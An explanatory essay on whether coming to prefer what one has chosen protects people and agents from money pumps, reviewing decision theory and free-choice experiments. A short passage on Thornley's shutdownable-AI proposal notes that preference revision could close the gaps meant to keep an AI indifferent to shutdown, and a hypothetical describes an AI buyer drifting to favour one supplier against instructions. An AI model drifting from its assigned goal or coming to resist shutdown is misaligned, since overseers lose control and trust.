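# Coming to prefer what one has chosen: does it protect people and learning agents from exploitation?

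## What is post-choice preference revision, and what is it supposed to defend against?

People who choose between two closely matched options tend afterwards to rate the one they chose higher, and the one they rejected lower, than before. Post-choice preference revision (post-choice revision for short) is a change in an agent's preferences, caused by its own choice, that favours what it chose over what it rejected. An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person or a computer program. Psychologists have mostly treated the tendency as a bias. It may also be useful, because an agent that settles firmly on what it has chosen is harder to persuade into a series of switches that leads back to where it started.

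Ines, a nurse, has two job offers. The hospital pays a little more, the clinic is closer to home, and for two weeks she cannot decide which is better. She accepts the clinic job. By the end of the month, she thinks the clinic is clearly better and has trouble remembering what appealed to her about the hospital. Neither offer has changed, and she has not yet worked at either place.

Now suppose Ines has signed with the hospital but is still wavering when a recruiter offers to swap her contract for one at the clinic. He fills posts for both employers and keeps whatever he saves them in pay. She has nothing against the clinic, so she may well agree. The next day he offers to take her back at the hospital for $500 a year less. A $500 difference was never enough to decide between the jobs, so she may well agree again. If she accepts both offers, she ends up at the hospital earning $500 a year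 less than she first signed for, though neither swap looked foolish when she made it. If she had come to prefer the clinic as soon as she chose it, she would have refused the second swap.

### Preferences, gaps and sourings

Decision theorists would say that Ines had a preferential gap between the two jobs. They define the term using a single relation, "at least as preferred as", which can hold in one direction, in both, or in neither.

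| Attitude to A and B | Is A at least as preferred as B? | Is B at least as preferred as A? | What happens if A becomes slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for A | Yes | No | The preference survives a small enough loss |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | The agent now prefers B |
| Preferential gap | No | No | The agent may still prefer neither |

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the distinction matters only if there is some further difference between them, since replacing every indifference in a well-behaved set of preferences with a gap, and changing nothing else, makes the agent no easier to exploit. That difference, shown in the last column of the table, is how the agent responds when one option is soured or sweetened.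 A souring of an option, written A-, is the same option made worse in one respect the agent cares about, and a sweetening, A+, is the option made better in one such respect. Someone who is indifferent between two identical $50 notes will prefer one of them if it comes with an extra dollar. Ines still preferred neither option when the hospital's pay fell by $500, which shows that she had a gap.

Preferences with gaps are incomplete, and this puts them at odds with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. In that theory there is a function u that gives every possible outcome o a number, and an agent ranks its options by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Option X is at least as preferred as option Y exactly when

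Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o).

An agent of this kind has no gaps, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It also has no cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Preferences can form a circle for innocent reasons. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the taste of three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

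### The dean's three contracts

The classic illustration of the trouble such a circle can cause comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, which Gustafsson retells. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). When the salaries differ by only $500, the candidate prefers the higher rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But A and C differ by $1,000, which is enough for the candidate to prefer C to A.

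The dean, who has heard about all this, gives the candidate contract A and hints that C might be available for a payment. The candidate pays him $20 and gets C. The dean then offers B, which carries more prestige than C for slightly less pay, and collects another $20. Finally he offers A, which carries more prestige than B for slightly less pay, and collects $20 again. The candidate now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and nothing prevents the dean from starting again. After 84 rounds, the candidate would have paid more than his first year's salary.

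This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent, following its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. It works only if the candidate is willing to pay at each step. Gustafsson defends this assumption with the principle that if someone prefers C to A, they also prefer some slightly worse version of C to A. The candidate will therefore pay to swap to an option he prefers, as long as the dean keeps the price low enough.

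The second condition is that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is no sign of irrational preferences. A candidate who knew that the three offers were coming could avoid the dean's scheme by using foresight, which means predicting one's own later choices and taking them into account now. He would see that he was going to end up buying back contract A, so he would pay $20 for C, refuse B and stop. Other pumps work even against a candidate who looks ahead.

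In the dean's scheme, the candidate prefers each contract he buys to the one he gives up, so his preferences lead him round the circle. Ines could refuse either of the recruiter's swaps without acting against any preference of hers, and the recruiter might end up only moving her from one employer to the other. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and grants that such pumps are implausible as schemes for making money, though an agent who goes along with every step has still paid for something that was free. Preference revision would give Ines a preference where she had none, whereas it would have to reverse one the candidate already has, so that taking C made him prefer it to B.

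### The conjecture

In all these cases, Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. This is a reasonable way to find out what is wrong with a given set of preferences, but it describes people poorly if they revise their preferences as Ines did. It also leaves open whether revising helps them.

The idea that coming to prefer what one has chosen protects against exploitation comes from an online comment thread. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published an essay against an argument that had circulated in AI safety for some fifteen years. According to that argument, certain "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. A commenter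 on the essay raised choice-supportive bias, the tendency to see one's own past choices in a favourable light. The commenter thought that this bias and similar processes probably make people more coherent agents over time, and may also help them estimate more accurately what things are worth to them.

Thornley thanked the commenter and promised to think about the bias and how it applies. The rest of the reply discussed a different defence, a rule that an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. So the commenter's conjecture remained an impression, with no model or experiment to support it.

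The idea has some initial plausibility, because protection from a pump does not depend on which preferences an agent ends up with. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay defending the argument that Thornley attacks. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, and a person with any of these rankings will avoid paying to go in circles. Likewise, once Ines settles on either the clinic or the hospital, the recruiter can no longer exploit her. A crude habit of favouring whatever she happened to pick might settle her preference as well as careful thought would. This is also a reason for unease, since a ranking can be consistent even if the person had no reason to adopt it.

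Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that violations of coherence leave people worse off, or that people fail to learn to avoid the violations that do. If they are right, post-choice revision guards against a danger that few people meet. This doesn't affect Gustafsson's claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks it is irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet a dean with three contracts, because whether a person is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to land in. But the commenter's claim was about usefulness, which depends heavily on how often people meet money pumps and how much they lose to them.

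### A changed preference, a rule and a better estimate

Suppose Ines works at the clinic and turns down the recruiter's offer of the hospital job at $500 less. Her refusal could have at least three explanations.

Post-choice revision may explain why she turns the offer down. Choosing the clinic would have changed her preference, so that she now likes it better than the hospital.

She may instead have the same preferences as before, including the gap, and follow a rule about her past choices. She gave up the hospital job at full pay, so she will not take it at lower pay. Thornley, who comments on the forum LessWrong as EJT, describes an agent's past plan in such cases as a tiebreaker. It decides between options that the agent would have no preference between if they came up without that plan.

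Or she may now have a better estimate of the preferences she had all along. In that case, a short journey to work always mattered a great deal to her, but she had not realised how much until she had to choose.

Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at choices beyond the one refusal. The recruiter could offer the hospital job back at its original pay. Ines would refuse if she had revised her preference or had a better estimate, but she might accept if she were following the rule, since she would get back exactly what she gave up. To tell a revised preference from a better estimate, we need to know what would have happened if she had picked the hospital on a whim. Revision would have made her prefer the hospital, whereas with a better estimate she would still have discovered that she wanted the short journey and regretted her choice. Psychologists face this problem in free-choice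 experiments, where people rate items, choose between some of them and rate them again, because a higher second rating could reflect either a revised preference or a better estimate.

The first two explanations allow different choices beyond the single refusal. This matters if a preference is nothing more than a reliable pattern of choice, because then someone who always refuses the worse hospital contract prefers the clinic to it, whatever she says about rules. EJT gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to give up A for B+, an improved version of B. An agent following the rule can do this, but one with complete preferences cannot, because its willingness to trade in both directions would show that it was indifferent between A and B, and it would then have to prefer B+ to A. The explanations also differ if a lottery decides between the two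 jobs. Ines would give up something to improve the clinic's odds if she had revised her preference, but she need not if she were only following the rule.

That last difference matters in practice for Thornley's own work. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down. The idea is that a system with the right gaps in its preferences will not give anything up to influence when it is shut down. A rule about past choices would preserve those gaps, but post-choice revision would close them one at a time as the system made choices, and could do so in favour of whatever it happened to have done first.

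Whether the revision protects an agent is therefore a separate question from whether an agent ought to have it. Answering the first means working out which pumps fail against an agent that revises, what the agent loses by revising, and whether it is better off by the preferences it had before the first choice in the series or only by those it has acquired since.

The second question hardly arises for Ines, who doesn't have to justify to anyone which job she likes, but it does arise for an AI system that a company has told to buy from two suppliers and favour neither. Suppose the system places its first order with one of them, more or less at random, and rates that supplier higher from then on. It may have become harder to exploit, but it has also stopped doing what the company asked. Researchers call this goal drift, a change over time in what an AI system pursues, away from the goal it was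 given or trained to have. It would be a defect in that system even if no trader ever tried to exploit it.

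## Do people come to prefer what they have chosen?

Post-choice revision can protect people from a money pump only if they actually revise their preferences. For half a century, psychologists took their evidence for this from the free-choice paradigm, which compares people's ratings before and after a choice. In 2008, an economist pointed out that the paradigm would give the same result even if nobody's preferences had changed. Later studies that avoid this problem still find an effect on average, but it is smaller than the early studies suggested, and a large experiment with money at stake found none.

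### Brehm's experiment

The paradigm comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm. For *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), he recruited 225 women from psychology classes at the University of Minnesota, supposedly to do consumer research. He showed each woman eight articles worth between $15 and $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio. She inspected them for about 15 minutes and rated how desirable each one was from 1 to 8.

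Brehm then told her that she would receive one of the articles as payment and could choose between two that he had picked at random. In fact he picked them by looking at her ratings. One was always an article she had rated fairly high, at about 5, 6 or 7. For some women the other was only half a point to a point and a half lower, which made the choice hard. For the rest it was two or three points lower, which made the choice easy. Once she had chosen, he put the article back in its box, tied it with string and placed it with her belongings so that she would believe it was hers. (When he finally explained that nobody was getting anything, only two or three women showed resentment.)

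Next she read short reports on four of the articles, each listing good and bad points. For about half the women, the four included the two they had just chosen between. Finally, each woman rated all the articles again, with none of them in sight.

Researchers usually measure this effect by the spreading of alternatives, which is the rise in the chosen option's rating minus the rise in the rejected option's rating. Brehm first subtracted the change he expected from the unreliability of the ratings alone, which he estimated from the articles he had not offered. Among women who had read nothing new about their two articles, a hard choice raised the chosen article by 0.26 points and lowered the rejected one by 0.66, a spread of 0.92. An easy choice produced a spread of 0.62, and the difference could be due to chance. Among women who had read about their two articles, the spread was 0.79 after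 a hard choice and 0.11 after an easy one.

Brehm also gave thirty women an article without letting them choose. On average their liking for it did not change, so owning something was apparently not enough to make it more attractive. He concluded that a hard choice creates an uncomfortable conflict, known as cognitive dissonance, between what people chose and the merits of what they gave up. He thought people change their ratings to reduce this conflict.

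Thirty other women chose between two similar things, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. In this group the spread mostly disappeared or reversed. Only three of the eleven women with a hard choice (27%) shifted in the expected direction, compared with 59% of women choosing between dissimilar things. Eleven is a small sample, but if the result is right, people revise their preferences mainly when the options differ in kind, as a shorter journey differs from higher pay. Preferential gaps tend to arise between options like these, so people would be revising where they most need to.

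Brehm's main results left out the 48 women who chose the article they had originally rated lower, and this exclusion turned out to matter a good deal.

### A spread without any change of mind

Keith Chen first set out the objection in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance* (2008). He argued that psychologists had treated ratings as perfect measures of people's liking. If ratings contain any error, a choice between two items is further evidence about which one the person liked more from the start.

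An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose people's liking for each poster in a collection is either 5 or 7 out of 10, with the two equally common, and never changes. Each time they rate a poster, their rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A poster rated 6 could then be a 5 rated too high or a 7 rated too low. Now suppose 100 people have each given two posters a 6 and are asked to choose one. Those who like one poster more will take it, and the others will pick at random. Then they all rate both posters again.

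| True liking for the two posters | Number of people | Average second rating of the chosen poster | Average second rating of the rejected poster | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 50 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 and 7 | 25 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

Half of these people preferred one poster all along, although their first ratings didn't show it. Their choice and their second ratings both do. Nobody in the example has changed their mind, yet across the whole group the chosen poster rises by half a point and the rejected one falls by half a point. This one-point spread is slightly larger than the one Brehm found.

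According to *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018), the mistake was discovered because researchers had simplified the experiment for monkeys and small children, who can't rank a long list of objects. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) describes one of these studies, by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The experimenters found three items that a four-year-old seemed to like equally. The child chose between two of them, A and B, and then between the rejected one and the third, C. The experimenters reasoned that children who took A should then choose B and C equally often, unless rejecting B had made them like it less. Children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, which looked like a change of preference.

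But the children probably already had slight preferences among the three items. Three items can be ranked in six ways, and a child who picks A over B probably ranks them ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of these three rankings, C is above B. Children whose preferences never changed would therefore choose B over C about a third of the time, and 37% is no lower than that.

Brehm's comparison group of women who received a gift does not solve the problem either. A woman who chose the article she had rated lower probably liked it more than her rating suggested. Brehm removed all 48 such women, leaving only choosers whose choices matched their first ratings, while the gift group still included women who would have chosen the article they had rated lower. Brehm analysed the 48 separately and found that their ratings had also moved, if anything, towards what they chose, but noisy ratings would produce the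 same shift.

### Choosing after both ratings

Chen and Risen needed a comparison group whose choices they knew but could not have influenced the second ranking, so they had this group choose last. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked all fifteen again before choosing between the two prints they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking.

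Students who chose a print after the first ranking but before the second showed a spread of 2.20 places. Those who chose after both rankings showed a spread of 1.75 places in favour of the print they later chose, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data using Brehm's method, leaving out students in the first group who had chosen their ninth-ranked print and comparing the rest with everyone in the second group. This produced a statistically significant effect of choice.

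The result may have been weak because the choices hardly mattered. Each student made twelve and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints. So Chen and Risen repeated the experiment with 100 students who each made a single choice at each stage and knew they would get what they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. The difference just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). On these figures, about half of the spread that psychologists would have attributed to choosing existed before anyone chose.

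Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, used simulated participants to demonstrate the problem. They gave each of 80 items a fixed score for how much a participant liked it, added random errors to produce two sets of ratings, and let the scores guide the choices. After 10,000 runs, items that had started with equal ratings showed a clear spread, while items that had started far apart showed almost none. The statistical error can therefore also produce this contrast between hard and easy choices, which psychologists had long regarded as a sign of dissonance. The contrast arises because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings.

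Chen and Risen had also offered a proof that people with fixed preferences always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong by building a model that meets all of its assumptions but can produce a negative spread. The result holds when both items have the same first rating, as in the poster example. When the first ratings are far apart, a different error can make the spread negative. Very high and very low ratings are often partly luck, so the two items' ratings tend to be closer together the second time. Selinger and Tapp proved that the positive and negative errors cancel if experimenters draw the two positions in the ranking at random for each person, rather than always comparing the seventh with the ninth.

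Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the paradigm is flawed, but they think the positive spreads that psychologists kept finding still point to a real effect, because the flaw need not produce a positive spread. I&M-style simulations weaken this argument. Most free-choice experiments used closely matched items, and with such items the flaw usually favours a positive spread. Better evidence has to come from experiments that remove the flaw.

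### How large is the effect, and how long does it last?

Researchers usually express the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from experiments that dealt with the error and got a d of 0.26. An earlier pooled estimate, from studies that had not dealt with it, was 0.61.

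Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) had much more evidence. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, they combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the paradigm that avoid the error, and found a d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that the effect was explained by publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

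In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the two groups differed by one place in a ranking of fifteen prints. That is a d of about 0.38, close to 0.40. We would see an effect of this size if people, on average, moved the chosen print up half a place and the rejected one down half a place.

Small studies can easily miss an effect this modest. The blind choice, which Tali Sharot and others introduced in 2010, is one way to avoid the statistical error. They told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick one anyway. The screen showed only strings of nonsense, for two thousandths of a second, so the picks could not reveal any preference. People still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer chose for them. However, *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017),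 which used a blind choice between landscape pictures with 44 people, found no difference between chosen and rejected pictures (p = 0.62).

Dissonance has also been studied in induced-compliance experiments, where people write an essay against their own opinion and supposedly come to agree with it. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) cast doubt on whether these experiments provide robust evidence of dissonance. That weakens the theory Brehm was testing more than it weakens the 2021 estimate, which comes from choices between items and does not depend on why people revise their preferences.

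Most of these experiments end within an hour, whereas a recruiter could call Ines back months after she signed. Coppin and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, describe two early studies that tested people after longer delays and got conflicting results. Frey and colleagues found that the spread in ratings of books held steady for half an hour. Walster asked people to choose between jobs and found no spread immediately afterwards. After four minutes the ratings had moved in favour of the rejected job, which Walster attributed to regret. After fifteen minutes they favoured the chosen job, and by ninety minutes the effect had gone. If people do go through a few minutes of regret, a trader who called back then could persuade them more easily than before they chose.

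*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, by Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), is the longest follow-up. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, 39 undergraduates rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they thought they would be there. They then chose between similar destinations and rated them all again, first straight away and then about three years later. The researchers concluded that the change in preferences had lasted.

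Izuma and Murayama have two reservations about the evidence that the effect lasts. First, Sharot and colleagues estimated the statistical error from choices that participants made only after the final ratings, three years on. These late choices may be a poorer guide to what people liked at the beginning, which would make the comparison underestimate the error and overstate the lasting effect. Second, Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference from the comparison choices in the first session, but not three years later. The effect may last for years, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

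### Do people's later choices change too?

Rating something more highly after choosing it doesn't protect people from a money pump if they still accept the next offer. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again when real money depends on the choice.

The experimenters recruited 720 people in Britain through an online platform and offered them pairs of lotteries. In one pair, for example, the "target" lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50, while its rival gave a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise paid £1.70. Neither is obviously better. Before seeing the rival, each participant chose between the target and a third lottery, which the experimenters had made plainly worse or plainly better than the target, for instance by lowering or raising the chance of the larger prize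 by five percentage points. Nearly everyone took the better lottery, so the experimenters could decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone or learning anything about people's tastes.

Each participant made eight choices of this obvious kind and then eight between a target and its rival. The experimenters then drew one of the sixteen choices at random and paid out whatever the chosen lottery produced. Participants who had earlier chosen the targets preferred them to their rivals 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had earlier rejected them (p = 0.37). Even in the four pairs where opinion was most divided, the two groups preferred the target at similar rates, 60% and 58%.

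The analysis covers the 586 people who never chose a plainly worse lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had aimed for 650, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the pooled studies' d of 0.40.

This is strong evidence that merely choosing a lottery does not make it more attractive. It has less bearing on Ines, who gave up higher pay for a shorter journey. Someone who takes a 37% chance of a prize over a 32% chance of the same prize gives up nothing, and so has nothing to come to terms with afterwards. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge this, and leave open whether choices with a real trade-off change economic preferences. A lottery with stated odds and prizes is also harder to reinterpret than a job.

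People seem to revise their preferences when they choose between foods. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reports experiments in which people made a long series of choices from a limited set of items, sometimes facing the same pair twice. In the model that best predicted the later choices, an item gains value each time a person chooses it and loses value each time the person rejects it. The researchers found the same pattern in data from other food-choice studies. But these people chose freely, so the conclusion depends on how well the model separates the effect of a choice from the preference that led to it. The lottery experiment avoids this problem through random assignment.

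### Faces that people never chose

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence from a card trick that later choices can change. The experimenter showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, holding up each pair for four seconds and then laying the photographs face down. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the participant then picked up the chosen photograph and explained the choice.

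In three of those six, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand participants the face they had not chosen. Participants caught 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw the face they had originally chosen. At the end of the experiment, they said they had suspected something in a further 13%. In the remaining two thirds, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

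After explaining each choice, participants rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then chose again from all fifteen pairs, this time without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own. When the experimenter had handed them the photograph they chose, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, that fell to 43.8%, meaning they more often chose the face they had first turned down.

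The 56.6% figure is fairer because it includes every swap. People who failed to notice a swap may have had weaker preferences to begin with, and leaving out those who noticed would exaggerate the effect, just as dropping 48 women from Brehm's study did.

The swaps also affected the final ratings. People rated their original choice 1.2 points above the other face when there had been no trick, but only 0.2 points above it after a swap. The gap shrank mostly because they liked the face they had rejected more. To address Chen and Risen's objection, Johansson and colleagues regrouped the results by whether the participant had ended up with the left or the right face, which the random swaps had partly decided. The two groups' final ratings still differed, with a d of 0.73, well above the 0.40 from the pooled studies.

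Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether people had warmed to the rejected face simply because they had looked at it longer. It had 40 new participants and no ratings between the two rounds of choices. Half went through the same card trick, and stuck with their original choice 83.3% of the time when there was no swap and about 62% of the time after one. The other half were openly given either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and looked at it for ten seconds. Of those given the rejected face, 78.3% stuck with their original choice, compared with 88.3% of those given the chosen one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

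So looking at the face for longer does not seem to be enough. But the statistical tests treat each person's six choices as if they came from six different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. This matters most for the comparison between 62% and 78.3%, which only just reached significance. The participants had also given reasons for their supposed choices, so Johansson and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from believing they had chosen a face and how much from defending the choice aloud.

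The experiment most relevant to Ines would have people make a difficult choice with something real at stake, then later let them swap back at a small loss. The face experiment let people swap but had nothing at stake, and the lottery experiment, which had real stakes, didn't begin with a difficult choice. Together with the pooled studies, these experiments suggest that choosing usually slightly changes how people see their options, that this change may fade within hours, and that it sometimes affects what they choose next. A small change could be enough when someone is as undecided as Ines was. But it would only make her more likely to refuse, and a recruiter who can keep calling back needs her to say yes just occasionally.

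## Why does choosing change a preference?

Psychologists disagree about why people come to prefer what they choose, and their explanations predict that different people would resist the recruiter. If Ines's preference for the clinic grew after she signed, as a way to quiet her doubts, she should be hardest to tempt away when those doubts were strongest. If it grew while she was making up her mind, she should be hardest to tempt away when she signed with confidence, and a choice made on a whim would hardly protect her.

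### Easing discomfort or explaining oneself

Leon Festinger, whose theory of cognitive dissonance Brehm tested, thought that people find it unpleasant when their actions don't fit their beliefs and desires. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) explains that an action fits if it is the best way for the person to get what they want, given what they believe. Once Ines has signed with the clinic, she can't easily undo that, but she can decide that pay matters less than she thought.

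On this theory, the preference changes after the choice, and changes more when the choice was harder, which would help someone as undecided as Ines. But the change serves to relieve her discomfort, so the protection would be a side effect. She might relieve the discomfort just as well by telling herself that the two jobs are much the same, and then the recruiter's next offer could still tempt her.

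In 1967, Daryl Bem argued that choosing can change a preference without causing any discomfort. He thought people have little direct insight into why they act as they do, so they infer what they like from what they have done, as an onlooker would. When someone asks Ines which job she prefers, she remembers taking the clinic job and concludes that she must like it more.

As Cushman describes Bem's theory, choosing changes people's view of their preferences but not the preferences themselves. Cushman objects that people in free-choice experiments are also more likely to choose the same item again. The evidence is mixed. The British lottery experiment found no such effect, but people in the card trick often went on to pick a face they had first turned down. Cushman also objects that people do feel the discomfort that Bem left out. They report it, and researchers have found physiological signs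 of it.

If Bem is right, Ines is protected only if she thinks back to her choice when the recruiter calls. She would also learn little about her tastes from a choice she knew she had made by tossing a coin. Resistance to exploitation would again be a side effect, or luck. The philosopher Adina Roskies, in a commentary on Cushman's article, suggests that people may have evolved to work out what others believe and want, and then turned that ability on themselves. In that case, explaining one's own choices may have no function.

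### Working out what one likes

In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) propose that much of the change happens before people choose. People start with only a rough idea of what each option is worth to them. When two options seem about equally good, they think harder, notice things they had overlooked and adjust their estimates until they feel confident enough to choose.

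To test this, Lee and Daunizeau showed 123 French speakers pictures of 108 sweet snacks. In two rounds, the participants rated how much each snack pleased them and, after each rating, said how sure they were of it. They also chose between the snacks in pairs and said how confident they were in each choice. Each snack appeared in only one pair, and in at least half the pairs the two snacks had very similar ratings. As in Chen and Risen's experiments, one group (65 people) made their choices after the first round of ratings and the other (58 people) after the second.

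The spread was 5.03 points for people who made their choices between the two ratings and 2.64 for those who made them after both. About half of the first group's spread therefore probably came from the statistical error. The remaining 2.40 points are hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). Second ratings also matched people's choices better than first ratings did, and the improvement was larger in the group that made their choices between the two ratings.

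All of this fits either theory, because people could have changed their ratings during the choice or after it. Lee and Daunizeau thought the theories made opposite predictions about how the spread would vary with how sure people said they were, so they looked at that relationship.

| | If people are reducing dissonance | If people are refining their estimates | What Lee and Daunizeau found |
|---|---|---|---|
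| More certain of the first ratings | Larger spread | Smaller spread | Smaller spread |
| More confident in the choice | Smaller spread | Larger spread | Larger spread |

If people refine their estimates while choosing, their ratings should change more when they are unsure how much they like the two snacks, because they have more to work out. Dissonance should instead be worst for people who are certain that the snack they gave up was just as good. People who think until they favor one option should also feel most confident when their estimates of the two have moved furthest apart, so larger changes in ratings should come with greater confidence. If discomfort drives the change, ratings should change most after the choices people are least confident about.

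The results matched the refinement theory on both counts, but neither result is decisive. People reported their confidence after choosing, so they might already have started talking themselves into the choice. Lee and Daunizeau reply that this can't explain the result for certainty, because people rated their certainty before choosing. But the link between certainty and spread was not significantly stronger among people who chose between the ratings than among people who chose last (p = 0.096), so the statistical error could account for it. The link between confidence and spread was significantly stronger among those who chose between the ratings, but only just (p = 0.049).

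Lee and Daunizeau also acknowledge that, as far as they know, they were the first to state these predictions for dissonance theory. A defender of the theory could therefore reject them. Slower choices also went with a smaller spread, though one might expect people who think for longer to revise more. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people settle for less confidence as time passes, so the slowest choices are those where neither option ever came to seem clearly better. They accept that response times don't clearly support their theory.

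If they are right about slow choices, Ines may still have had a preferential gap after choosing. She spent two weeks unable to decide, and may have signed mainly because she had to give an answer. Refining her estimates would then protect her least in the kind of case where a recruiter could exploit her.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to measure the change while people were choosing. They asked 178 people online to choose between 50 pairs of snacks. About two thirds of the participants saw a rating slider under each snack during the choice. Some of them chose by setting one slider higher than the other. By the time they had chosen, their ratings of the two snacks had moved apart by an average of 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. Others set the sliders and then clicked on the snack they wanted, and their ratings had moved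 apart by 4.0 points.

When everyone rated the snacks again at the end, the spread was only about 2 points in each group, including the people who had chosen without sliders. So in the groups with sliders, the ratings had moved closer together since the choice. If people were also reducing dissonance after they chose, the effect was too weak to keep the ratings apart.

People who chose with the sliders alone may have exaggerated the difference to make sure their choice registered, though this is less of a worry for those who also clicked on a snack. Lee and Holyoak also can't rule out that people decided first and then set the sliders to match. If the result is right, a recruiter would do better to wait a while after the decision.

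Lee and Daunizeau accept that people may also revise their preferences after choosing. The best evidence for this comes from Sharot's blind choices, which gave people nothing to deliberate about but still changed their ratings by about 0.07 points. Other studies by the same researchers found a spread of 0.38 when people made a normal choice after the first rating and before the second, and 0.11 when they chose after both ratings. The difference of 0.27 is the effect of an ordinary choice, about four times that of a blind one. If these figures are comparable, most of the change happens while people are deciding. But a blind choice gives people little to regret, so a real decision might produce more change afterwards.

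Studies conflict on whether people must remember a choice for it to change their preference. Lee and Daunizeau cite one study that found the change only when people could recall what they had chosen, and an older one, from 2001, that found it in patients with amnesia. The older study was done before anyone had pointed out the statistical error. If the change can outlast the memory of the choice, it might protect someone who has forgotten what they turned down, which a rule about past choices could not do.

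When a preference changes during deliberation, the person is forming a better estimate of what they want, so the change is not strictly post-choice revision. It can still protect them from exploitation by closing a preferential gap, but its function is to help them choose well, and the protection is a side effect.

### Why invent reasons afterwards?

Cushman argues that liking something more because one has chosen it can be useful, even though the choice doesn't make the thing any better. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so they usually lead people to act well, but people often can't tell why. They can still look at what they did, invent beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and adopt them. Cushman calls these invented reasons a useful fiction because they did not cause the action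 but tend to improve later decisions.

Cushman gives the example of a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, though the women who avoid them don't know exactly why. A woman who explains her behaviour by deciding that the fish must be dangerous ends up with a true belief. She can then apply it to cases the taboo doesn't cover, for example by not feeding the fish to someone who is ill.

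This works only if the action carries some information. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and goes to the living room instead. If they then decided that they had never wanted cookies, they would be making a second mistake. If Ines picked the clinic because of a feeling she couldn't put into words, she may do well to turn that feeling into a definite preference, but if she tossed a coin, she has nothing to learn from the result.

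Cushman makes a similar point in reply to the psychologist Tom Stafford, who noted that blind choices shifted people's ratings by only about 1% of the scale. Cushman says that people who pick a holiday without seeing the options may reasonably conclude that they can learn little from their choice.

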